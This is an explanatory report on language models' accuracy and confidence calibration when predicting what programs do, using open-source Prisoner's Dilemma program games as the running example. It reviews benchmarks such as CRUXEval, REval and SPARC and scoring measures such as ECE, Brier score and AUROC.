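# Calibration of language model confidence when judging what a program will do

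## What does it mean for a model to be calibrated about a program?

A language model can read a program's source code and predict what the program will do without running it. It can also assign a confidence to each prediction. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence.

Suppose two players meet in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each chooses to cooperate or defect and each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. These players do not choose directly. Each submits a short Python program, and each program receives the text of the other before it returns "C" for cooperate or "D" for defect. One player has its rival's program in hand:

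```python
def play(rival_source):
    c = rival_source.count("C")
    d = rival_source.count("D")
    if c > d:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The player gives this code, along with its own program, to a language model and asks what the rival will do. The model answers that it is 90% sure the rival will cooperate. This report calls a model in this role the reader. The reader judges from the source code alone, without running anything.

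The program above cooperates with any rival whose text contains more capital Cs than capital Ds. Its own text contains two of each, so it defects against an exact copy of itself, which a quick reading can easily miss. But the result of a single game cannot show that 90% was the wrong number to give, just as one dry day does not prove a forecaster wrong for giving a 70% chance of rain. The player needs the reader's record over many programs and a way to score it.

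### Program games

A contest of this kind is a program game, or open-source game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, use the traditional payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the player's points first and the rival's second:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If neither player can see the other's code, each scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting scores 5 against a cooperator, where cooperating would score 3, and 1 against a defector, where cooperating would score 0. Both players reason this way, so both defect and score 1.

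Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proved that access to the code changes the outcome. His program compares its own text with the other player's, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both earn 3. If one player switches to any other program, the original program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player gains by replacing only their own program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so access to the code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Tennenholtz also proved a more general result: programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what that player could guarantee against opponents trying to minimize their score. With the payoffs above, that guaranteed amount is 1.

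Programs that cooperate only when their opponent's text matches their own will defect over a trivial difference. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two such programs that defect against each other because one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Later designs respond to the opponent's behaviour instead. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates with some small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the simulation does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating, and every level above it copies that. With ε at 5%, the chain averages about 20 levels.

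Other programs search for a proof that their opponent will cooperate with them. One is DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", which Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. It only searches for proofs up to a fixed length. If that limit is large enough, two copies of DupocBot find the proofs and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's.

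Simulation needs a safe way to run the rival's code, and proof search needs a rival whose behaviour has a short enough proof. A language model needs neither and will return a verdict on almost any code, but the verdict may be wrong. A conditional cooperator that cooperates only when a model judges that its rival will cooperate is therefore only as reliable as the model's judgement. The model's confidence matters as much as its verdict, because the cooperator has to decide when to act on the verdict.

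### What a player might ask

The most studied question is what a program returns on a given input. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) set the standard form of this task, called output prediction, with 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. In a program game, the input is itself a program, usually the player's own. To predict what the letter-counting rival returns, the reader would have to count the Cs and Ds in the player's code.

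A player can also ask a model about the middle of a run. In *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) asked models four questions: whether a given line executes, what value and type a variable holds, which statement comes next, and what the program finally outputs. The intermediate answers matter for trust because a model can reach the right verdict by luck. If it counts seven Cs and three Ds when the true counts are nine and four, but still judges the rival correctly, a player has reason to discount its next verdict. Chen and colleagues found that models do give inconsistent answers of this kind, for instance by naming the next statement correctly but getting the variable that determines it wrong.

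These questions differ a good deal in difficulty, even for one program. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) includes a contest program with a short loop. On a five-character input it prints 9. On a 1,002-character input it prints 251502, and partway through that run, just before pass 502 of the loop, its running total is 63250. Across 400 cases of this kind, the strongest model setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning, got 93.0% of the short-input outputs right, 77.0% of the long-input outputs and 63.5% of the values just after the loop. The longer inputs change the path, the size of the numbers and the length of the run, so length alone may not explain the drop. A model with these accuracies that gave 93% confidence to every answer would be about right on the short-input outputs but far too confident on the values just after the loop.

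In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) allow a model three answers about whether a program stops. "Terminates" means that the program stops on every input, "does not terminate" means that at least one input makes it run forever, and "unknown" means that the model cannot tell.

The broadest questions a player can ask cover every possible opponent, such as whether the letter-counting program ever cooperates with a defector. It cooperates with a program that always defects but carries a comment made of a dozen capital Cs, and the defector collects 5 points. Tracing one run will not usually reveal this, so the reader has to reason about all the programs that someone might submit. Research has mostly asked narrower questions. Even SPARC, the benchmark that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner built to test models on strategic code, pits each strategy against a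 single opponent that always cooperates.

### Why no reader can always be right

No method can correctly answer every question about what programs will do. Alan Turing proved this in 1936 for the question of whether a program halts. Suppose a testing program could always answer that question correctly. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the tester on the second program's own code, loops forever if the result is "halts", and stops if the result is "runs forever". The tester would be wrong about the second program either way, so no such tester can exist.

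Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends the result to every question about a program's behaviour, except those with the same answer for all programs. Whether a program cooperates is one such question. For any program and input, we can write a strategy that runs the program on that input, discards the result, and then returns "C". This strategy cooperates exactly when the program halts, so a reader that always judged cooperation correctly would solve the halting problem. The theorem also applies to language models, since they are programs too. It does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether two files are identical, which is why Tennenholtz's program never misjudges its opponent.

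Theorists usually use definitions to avoid the problem of programs that never halt. Tennenholtz used a language without loops, and Duclaux and colleagues admit only programs that halt on one another. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows the alternative of treating a program that never halts as a defector. In practice, a time limit has a similar effect, because anyone can find out what a program does by running it until the limit. The remaining obstacle is the computation required, or the danger of running a stranger's code.

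The theorem establishes only that every reader fails on some programs, not how many of those a player will meet. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that for one common type of Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer), a simple method settles the halting question for a share of programs that approaches 100% as programs grow. This is less encouraging than it looks, because in that model nearly every randomly chosen program runs off the end of its tape before it does anything of interest. Their proof does not work for machines whose tape has no end, and they warn that counts of "almost all" programs depend heavily on such details. Similarly, almost all C++ programs would be trivial if every text that fails to compile counted as one.

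The better evidence comes from programs that people wrote. Sultan and colleagues tested whether models could tell if a program terminates, using 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition. Some were written to exercise particular algorithms and others were taken from real software. Answering once per program, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.98 on terminating programs and 0.97 on non-terminating ones, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. So GPT-5 was nearly always right on this collection, even though termination is undecidable in general. These scores don't cover code written to fool the model.

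### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *Open the Oyster*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed models a Python function with a question about it, and asked for an answer and "a well-calibrated percent probability indicating the likelihood you believe your answer is correct". They also tried two follow-ups. In one, the model had to imagine that its answer was wrong and then give a new probability. In the other, a copy of the model with no memory of the exchange rated the answer. Asking for confidence works with any model that can follow instructions, including commercial models whose internals are hidden. However, the stated probabilities are coarse. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that they cluster on a few values.

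Token probability comes from the way a model writes. It produces text in small pieces, called tokens, and computes a probability for each candidate before picking one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that this is the only confidence signal that exists without anyone eliciting or interpreting it. Turning it into one number for a whole answer takes a choice. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, compute both the average of the token probabilities and their product:

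$$p_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(\tau_i), \qquad p_{\text{tot}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(\tau_i)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th of the answer's $n$ tokens. For an answer of two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the average is 0.85 and the product is 0.72. For a hundred tokens at 0.99 each, the average is 0.99 but the product is 0.37, so the same answer can look nearly certain or rather doubtful depending on the formula.

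Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) point out in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* that token probabilities describe choices about the next piece of text, whereas correctness depends on what the finished program does when it runs. They show two programs that a model wrote for the same task with about the same average token confidence. One compares every pair of elements in a list and passes its tests, while the other compares only neighbours and fails. Token probability is better suited to a model judging existing code, because the answer may be a single word and the probability then applies to the verdict itself. Spiess and colleagues do something similar when they ask the model whether its answer is true or false and take the probability of the token "True". But if a model reasons at length before its verdict, the reasoning may almost completely determine the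 final word. A high probability on "cooperates" could then mean only that the verdict follows from the reasoning, which may be wrong.

Researchers can also combine the two signals. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model expresses its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, where 9 stands for the range from 90% to 100%. The researchers then average the ranges' midpoints, weighted by the probability the model gives each digit. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.1, the result is 88%, compared with 95% from the written digit alone.

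Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated answers requires neither a stated figure from the model nor access to its internals. An evaluator asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its sampling, and takes the share of matching answers as its confidence. If eight of ten samples say the rival will cooperate, the confidence is 80%. Sultan and colleagues use a strict form, in which the verdict is "unknown" unless all ten samples agree. More samples take more compute but give a more precise measure, since four samples can yield only 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Agreement can also be high when the model is wrong, because a model that miscounts the Cs in the same way every time will repeat the same wrong answer.

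Researchers disagree about which of these signals to trust most. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that favour each of them, and finds that the ranking can change with how researchers measure it, even when the answers stay the same.

### Calibration and discrimination

In symbols, a reader is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

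Real data never contain enough verdicts at exactly 83% to check this directly, so researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compare confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

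$B_m$ is the set of verdicts in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of verdicts, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. A perfect score is zero. The score depends somewhat on how the bins are chosen, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out.

Suppose a model judges 200 programs, gets 140 right, and gives 70% confidence every time. Its ECE is zero, because all its verdicts fall into one bin where confidence and accuracy are both 70%. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which verdicts to trust, because it is the same for right and wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) gives this as the reason a low ECE can mislead on its own.

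A second reader is also right on 140 of the 200 programs. It gives 95% confidence on 100 of them and is right on 95, and it gives 45% on the other 100 and is right on 45. Its ECE is also zero, but the player now knows which half to rely on. The second reader's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, a property called discrimination that the flat 70% reader lacks.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that are won, with a tie normally counting as half a win. For the flat reader, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as a coin toss. The second reader has 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which make 8,400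 possible pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 5,225 of them and ties in 2,950, so the AUROC is 0.80.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Suppose a third reader makes the same verdicts as the second but raises the 95% confidences to 99% and the 45% confidences to 90%. The order is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.80, yet the third reader is badly overconfident. A player with a record of the third reader's past verdicts could correct the figures, but one who took them at face value would trust the 90% verdicts, which are wrong more than half the time.

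The Brier score responds to both faults. It is the mean squared gap between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. A reader that always states its own average accuracy $r$ scores $r(1-r)$, which is 0.21 for the flat reader. Spiess and colleagues use this as the baseline and report a model's proportional improvement over it, called the skill score. The second reader's 0.1475 is an improvement of about 30%. They mention that the German weather service treats a skill score of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

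Coverage is the share of programs that a reader gives a verdict on when it may decline some. The reader ranks the programs from most to least confident, gives verdicts down to some cut-off, and declines the rest. The curve of error against coverage plots the share of given verdicts that are wrong at each cut-off. The second reader's curve stays at 5% up to half coverage, then climbs to 30% at full coverage. The flat reader's curve is 30% throughout, because that reader has no basis for choosing which programs to skip.

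| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Error at half coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 95% or 45% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 5% |
| 99% or 90% | 0.245 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 5% |

The contrast between the first two rows also appears in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, a behavioural signal based on consensus, and a signal from inside the model. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart. The paper also split the Brier score into miscalibration and resolution, which measures how much accuracy varies with confidence. Consensus had more than double the resolution of stated confidence, a difference that ECE alone would have missed. The comparison is inexact because the pooled figures cover different questions for each signal.

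Some papers also use the name ECE for a different measure. Wang and colleagues calculate the gap between confidence and outcome for each answer, then average the gaps without binning. On that measure the flat reader scores 0.42 rather than zero, and it could lower its score to 0.30 by always claiming 100% confidence. The measure therefore rewards overconfidence in any reader that is right more than half the time, and its values can't be compared with those of binned ECE.

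If the only possible verdicts are "cooperates" and "defects", the verdicts in the example that are right 45% of the time are worse than their opposites, and the player should reverse them. This would raise the second reader's accuracy from 70% to 75%. Such low figures make more sense for output prediction, where 45% can be a respectable score because the right answer might be any of thousands of strings.

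Each of these measures describes a reader's performance on a particular collection of programs. The flat reader is calibrated only on collections where it is right 70% of the time, so it would be overconfident on a harder set of rivals. It can also be overconfident on part of a collection while calibrated on the whole. Suppose that 100 of its 200 verdicts are "cooperates", of which 50 are right, and 100 are "defects", of which 90 are right. The total is still 140, and the ECE is still zero. But the 50 wrong "cooperates" verdicts are false acceptances, defecting programs that the reader judged cooperative, and they leave a cooperating player with nothing. A player who cooperates on this reader's word will think the chance of a cooperative rival is 70% when it is 50%.

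## How often are models right about what a program will do, and which programs defeat them?

A player needs to know how often a model is right before it can judge the model's confidence. SPARC, a benchmark from Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, comes closest to the question a player in a program game would ask. It uses 239 strategies from Axelrod, a Python library of programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model reads the code of one strategy and predicts whether it will cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers got the correct answers by running each strategy for 10 rounds and checking whether it ever defected. The strategies range from 23 to 278 lines and average 76.

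The names in a program can reveal the answer, for instance if a class is called "Cooperator". So the researchers made two altered versions of the code that keep the same logic. The masked version removes the comments and replaces the class names with meaningless labels. The obfuscated version also replaces the names of functions, variables and parameters with random strings. The table shows some of the accuracies.

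| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, immediate answer | 81.7% | 77.2% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, written-out reasoning | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Small, immediate answer | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |
| Mistral Small, written-out reasoning | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

The best model, o4-mini, was wrong about roughly one strategy in eight. It got only about eight more wrong after obfuscation, so it didn't rely much on names. It may still have recognised some famous strategies by their structure, which renaming doesn't hide.

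Every model the researchers tested both ways did better when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Mistral Small gained the most on the original code, going from 40.2%, which is worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no question, to 79.7%.

### What the SPARC scores leave out

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report how many of the 239 strategies are cooperative, which makes the accuracies hard to interpret. If 60% are, always answering "yes" is right 60% of the time, and o4-mini, at 88% accuracy, makes 70% fewer mistakes than that. If 80% are, it makes only 40% fewer.

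A model that can't judge programs can still score well if most of the test programs have the same label. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, asked models whether a program runs successfully or halts with an error. Their dataset has five faulty programs for every valid one, so a model that always answered "error" would be right 83% of the time. To guard against this, they also asked which rule of the language the program breaks.

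The SPARC scores also combine false acceptances with false rejections, in which the model judged that a cooperative strategy would defect. An accuracy of 88% means about 29 mistakes, and a player who trusts the model loses far more if they are all false acceptances than if they are all false rejections.

Models were less accurate on the 85 strategies that use randomness, partly because chance affects what these programs do. A strategy that defects with a 5% chance in each round has a 60% chance of cooperating for all 10 rounds. If the label comes from a single run, even a reader that understands the program perfectly will be wrong 40% of the time when it answers "yes". The right response is "yes, with 60% confidence", but SPARC accepts only "yes" or "no", records no confidence, and does not let a model decline. We can therefore use its results to determine what a model's average confidence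 on these programs should have been, but not whether any model was calibrated.

The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher. The task is easier in one respect than a real program game, where a rival can respond to the player's source code as well as its moves.

### Accuracy on output prediction

There are newer results for output prediction. CRUXEval, the 2024 benchmark of short Python functions, was meant to be easy. Gu and colleagues had a language model write 102,000 functions, then kept only those that a good programmer could work out in a minute or so without taking notes. They excluded functions that use randomness, imports or difficult arithmetic. One of the remaining functions, slightly shortened, is:

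```python
def f(s):
    s = s.rstrip("a")
    return s.rstrip("e")
```

GPT-4 was right on 63% of the functions when it answered immediately and on 81% when it wrote out its reasoning. One function it got wrong uses the `rstrip` command, which removes every copy of a given letter from the end of a text. The function strips "a" first and then "e". For the input "xxxxaaee", GPT-4 predicted "xxxx", but the correct result is "xxxxaa" because the text still ends in "e" when the function tries to strip "a".

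*Debugging code world models* (2026) reports 85.0% accuracy in predicting program outputs for CWM, a model that Meta trained on records of programs running. Text made up 46% of the expected outputs but 73% of CWM's mistakes, perhaps partly because models read text in tokens rather than single letters. This is a concern for program games, because predicting a rival program that counts letters or compares strings requires the kind of text handling that CWM did worst.

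A second benchmark, REval, consists of Chen and colleagues' four questions about what happens as a program runs. It also scores whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Researchers have since used both benchmarks to test models' stated confidence.

Neither benchmark is much use for judging a model that can run code. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Codoku*, point out that such a model can get the answer by executing the program, without understanding it. Their puzzles are programs with missing pieces, which cannot run until the model fills the gaps. The completed program must follow a prescribed path and return a prescribed value. Five recent models were allowed to use any tools, and the best results were 77% on small puzzles and 54% on large ones. This task differs from reading a rival's program, but the results show that tools are of limited help when there is no complete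 program to run.

The most recent scores for models without tools come from *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*. In it, models predict programs' outputs on short and long inputs, and the values of several variables during the longer run.

| Model | Reasoning | Output, short input | Output, long input | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
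| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | minimal | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With high reasoning, all four models correctly predict at least 82% of the outputs on short inputs. They differ much more on the values inside the loop, where GPT-5.6 Sol gets 65.5% right and Qwen3.8-27B only 16.5%. These questions are strict, since an answer counts only if every value is right. Still, comparing the models only on outputs for short inputs would miss most of the difference between them.

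The reasoning setting affects accuracy even more than the choice of model does. GPT-5.6 Sol predicts half as many short outputs correctly with minimal reasoning as with high reasoning. A player who turns reasoning down to save money therefore needs a new record of the model's accuracy, because confidence that suited the old setting would be far too high.

Skill at writing code is not a good guide to skill at reading it. Gu and colleagues tested two models trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Both scored over 20 points higher than Code Llama, an ordinary code model, on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, but they showed no comparable advantage on CRUXEval. Training can also improve a model's reading of code without making it better at software work. In an experiment with a smaller version of CWM, training on records of running programs raised its CRUXEval score from 44.6% to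 73.9% but left its score at fixing real software about the same.

### Does hard code look hard?

Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* that the programs that defeat models are often easy to spot. Spotting them could prevent many mistakes. The researchers took functions from popular Python projects and older benchmarks, and scored each one on nine measures of complexity, such as how deeply its loops are nested and how many outside libraries it calls. They put a function in the higher-complexity group if at least six of its nine scores were in the top quarter, and in the lower-complexity group if at least six were in the bottom quarter. They left out the rest. Ten models averaged 72% accuracy on output prediction in the lower-complexity group and 36% in the higher-complexity group. No problem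 from the older benchmarks, including CRUXEval, was in the higher-complexity group.

They also found that models failed more often when the call chain, the number of functions involved in producing a result, was longer. The correlation between chain length and success was -0.61 when models predicted the values that control loops and -0.47 when they predicted which branches a program takes. Zero would mean no relationship, and -1 is the strongest negative relationship. One likely reason is that errors carry forward. If a model gets each function right 90% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, it will be right 81% of the time on a chain of two functions but only 43% on a chain of eight.

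The branch results matter especially to a player, because a rival's choice to cooperate often depends on a single "if". Models got an average of 76% of a program's branches right in the lower-complexity group. In the higher-complexity group they got 49%, about what coin tosses would achieve, and the best model got 55%. In one of the output failures, a single branch decided the answer. The function returns "nan" ("not a number") as soon as it receives "nan" as an input, but Gemini 3 Pro treated "nan" as an ordinary finite number, skipped the rest of the condition, and answered that the function returns nothing.

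Two features of the study exaggerate how well complexity would predict errors in a program game. First, the study left out programs of middling complexity, which makes correlations stronger than they would be across all programs. Second, some of the difficulty lies in writing out the answer, since real software often returns large structured objects, while a model in a program game only has to answer "C" or "D". The researchers normally showed models the layout of the answer with its values left blank. Without this help, the five main models' average accuracy fell from 39% to 24% in the higher-complexity group, but only from 74% to 72% in the lower-complexity group.

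Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, found nearly the opposite. They tested four reasoning models on 427 short programs, with twelve inputs each: five ordinary ones, five edge cases such as empty lists or very large numbers, and two invalid ones. Success rates ranged from 85% to 98%. The programs that the models got wrong averaged 11.7 lines and the others 10.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The programs they got wrong were also less complex, with an average cyclomatic complexity (a count of the independent paths through a program) of 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the programs they got right.

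The type of input mattered more than the length. Together, the four models got 5.9% of answers wrong on ordinary inputs and 10.8% wrong on edge cases. The most common errors were in calculation. Given a list of 50 "a"s and 50 "b"s, Gemini 2.5 Flash counted 48 of each, which could easily lead it to misjudge the letter-counting rival. Given the correct result of the step that had gone wrong, the models fixed 58% of these calculation errors, so many of the failures were isolated mistakes in programs that the models otherwise followed.

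### How both results can be true

The two studies used very different programs. Those in the Abdollahi study average 8 to 12 lines and have few branches, so their complexity hardly varies. More than a third come from an extended version of HumanEval, whose problems were never in the higher-complexity group in the Liu study. Because the Abdollahi study used only simple programs, it can't show what happens when programs become complex.

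The inputs differed too. Liu and colleagues used one input per function, taken from existing tests. Abdollahi and colleagues looked for extreme ones. For example, they gave a string of 202 brackets to a function that measures how deeply brackets are nested. The function is simple, but it is easy to lose count of the brackets, and no measure of the code's complexity would reflect that difficulty.

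The choice of models explains less. The Liu average includes models with reasoning turned off and a version of CWM that had not finished training. But Gemini 3 Pro, which is newer than any model in the Abdollahi study, got only 44% of the outputs right in the higher group.

Unlike the Liu study, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* found no consistent link between complexity and error, even though its programs have cyclomatic complexities from 3 to 212. Most of these programs come from programming contests, where solutions are usually self-contained. The harder functions in the Liu study call other functions and libraries, and pass complicated objects between them. These connections may cause more errors than the number of branches does. One result in the contest study fits this explanation. The study included one routine from a real library, NetworkX,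 with 30 different inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions about it correctly, and every other model and setting got none right. One routine is weak evidence, but a player who meets code like this should expect a verdict little better than a guess.

Length is a similarly uncertain guide to difficulty. Marinov and colleagues found that open-source models did worse on sets of programs with medians of 106 and 786 lines than on a set with a median of 19 lines. But people wrote the shortest set, a language model translated the middle one from C++, and a random generator produced the longest. The longer programs were also less like ordinary code, so either difference could explain the decline. The same models did especially poorly when the researchers swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction, even though the prompt gave the new rules.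 SPARC's obfuscation is a milder test because it changes only names, not what Python's symbols mean.

### Should a player decline long programs?

A simple policy would be to decline any program over 200 lines. It would not have prevented a single mistake on CRUXEval, where every function has at most 13 lines. It would also accept this program:

```python
import hashlib

def play(rival_source):
    h = hashlib.md5(rival_source.encode()).hexdigest()
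    return "C" if h[0] in "01234567" else "D"
```

The program computes an MD5 hash, a random-looking string derived from its rival's text, and cooperates if the first character is a digit from 0 to 7, which happens for about half of all texts. The code is easy to understand, but finding the answer requires a long calculation that models do badly without running code. Abdollahi and colleagues report that Claude 4 Sonnet failed on a function that uses the same hash. A sensible reader would give the program about a 50% chance of cooperating. Meanwhile, the 200-line rule would reject a 300-line program whose first instruction is to return "D", although any competent reader could judge it.

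Sultan and colleagues found that models get worse at predicting termination as programs get longer. Length is a less useful warning for output prediction, where better signs of difficulty are long call chains, outside libraries, hashing, randomness, and loops that repeat many times.

How hard a program is to predict depends on its input as well as its code. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* compared 2,397 pairs of answers in which the same model read the same Python program with a short input and a longer one. In 528 pairs the model was right on the short input and wrong on the longer one, and in 147 it was the other way around. Because the code was identical within each pair, warning signs in the code alone could not have distinguished the right answer from the wrong one.

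A player can make some rivals easier to judge by submitting a short program, because the rival's input is usually the player's own program. For example, the letter-counting rival is much easier to judge when the player's program has 10 lines than when it has 500.

Complexity is still a rough guide to whether a model will be right. The Liu study had equal numbers of lower- and higher-complexity problems. On output prediction, a model with the average accuracy of the ten tested would be wrong on 46% of all the problems, but on only 28% of those it answered if it declined the higher-complexity half. If it instead answered every problem, giving 72% confidence on the lower-complexity ones and 36% on the higher-complexity ones, it would be calibrated on this collection, with an AUROC of 0.68. That AUROC is probably higher than it would be if the study had included problems of intermediate complexity,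 but it is a reasonable benchmark for a model's own confidence to beat.

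## Does the confidence a model states match how often it is right?

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of stated confidence about code. They gave six models (DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three sizes of Qwen3) the 3,152 questions in REval and the functions in CRUXEval, and asked them to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Average stated confidence was around 90% or higher on almost every task, including tasks on which the models were usually wrong.

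The paper's results tables give three scores for each model and task, but not accuracy or average confidence. Two of the scores can be misleading, but the three together are enough to calculate both missing figures.

### Two misleading scores

The score that the paper calls ECE is the unbinned average gap, which tends to reward overconfidence. Since an outcome $y$ is either 0 or 1, the gap for one answer with confidence $c$ splits into two parts:

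$$|y - c| = (y - c)^2 + c(1 - c)$$

The first part is the answer's contribution to the Brier score. The second is a penalty for stating a confidence other than 0% or 100%, and it is largest at 50%. A model can avoid the penalty by always stating 100%.

The other misleading score is the Performance Score, which compares the Brier score with that of a constant guess:

$$\text{PS} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\bar{c}\,(1-\bar{c})}$$

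Here $\bar{c}$ is the model's average stated confidence. Spiess and colleagues used accuracy instead, which makes the baseline the best constant forecast. With average confidence, the denominator shrinks towards zero as a model approaches total certainty, so the score can fall without limit. Qwen3-1.7B scored -5.1 when it predicted which statement comes next, much better than the -13.6 GPT-3.5 Turbo scored when it predicted whether a line of code executes, even though Qwen3-1.7B's confidence was further from the truth, with a Brier score of 0.577 against 0.317 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

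The Performance Score can also rise when the Brier score has not improved. When DeepSeek-R1 had to imagine that its answers about CRUXEval outputs were wrong and restate its confidence, its Performance Score rose from 0.258 to 0.752, while its Brier score stayed at 0.017. The Performance Score rose only because the model's average confidence moved away from its accuracy, which made the baseline easier to beat.

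### Working out what the models stated

The dependence on average confidence does have one use, because it lets us recover that average. Dividing the Brier score by 1 - PS gives $\bar{c}(1-\bar{c})$, and solving the quadratic gives $\bar{c}$:

$$\bar{c} = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 - 4B_0}}{2}, \qquad B_0 = \frac{\text{Brier}}{1 - \text{PS}}$$

For GPT-3.5 Turbo on line execution, $B_0$ is 0.317 / 14.566 = 0.0218, so the average stated confidence was 97.8%.

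Accuracy comes from a second set of scores, which Wang and colleagues calculated after Platt scaling. This method takes answers already marked right or wrong and fits a curve that converts stated confidence into a more realistic figure $c'$:

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Ac + B)}}$$

The fit chooses $B$ so that the average scaled confidence equals the share of right answers, so the same algebra, applied to the scaled scores, gives accuracy instead of stated confidence. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on line execution, $B_0$ is now 0.224 / 1.009 = 0.222, which corresponds to an accuracy of either 66.7% or 33.3%. It must be 66.7%, because a model whose stated confidence is always 98% has an average gap close to its error rate, and the paper reports a gap (its "ECE") of 0.338.

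Wang and colleagues scaled each fifth of the data with a curve fitted to the other four fifths, so the averages match only approximately. The algebra also allows a model that stated 2% confidence and was right 33% of the time, but that would contradict the paper's description of the models as overconfident.

The table gives the derived figures for four of the six tasks, with average stated confidence first and accuracy second.

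| Model | Does a line execute? | Next statement | Output, REval | Output, CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% / 97% | 93% / 73% | 95% / 97% | 98% / 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% / 90% | 94% / 63% | 92% / 88% | 90% / 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% / 95% | 90% / 62% | 93% / 95% | 87% / 56% |
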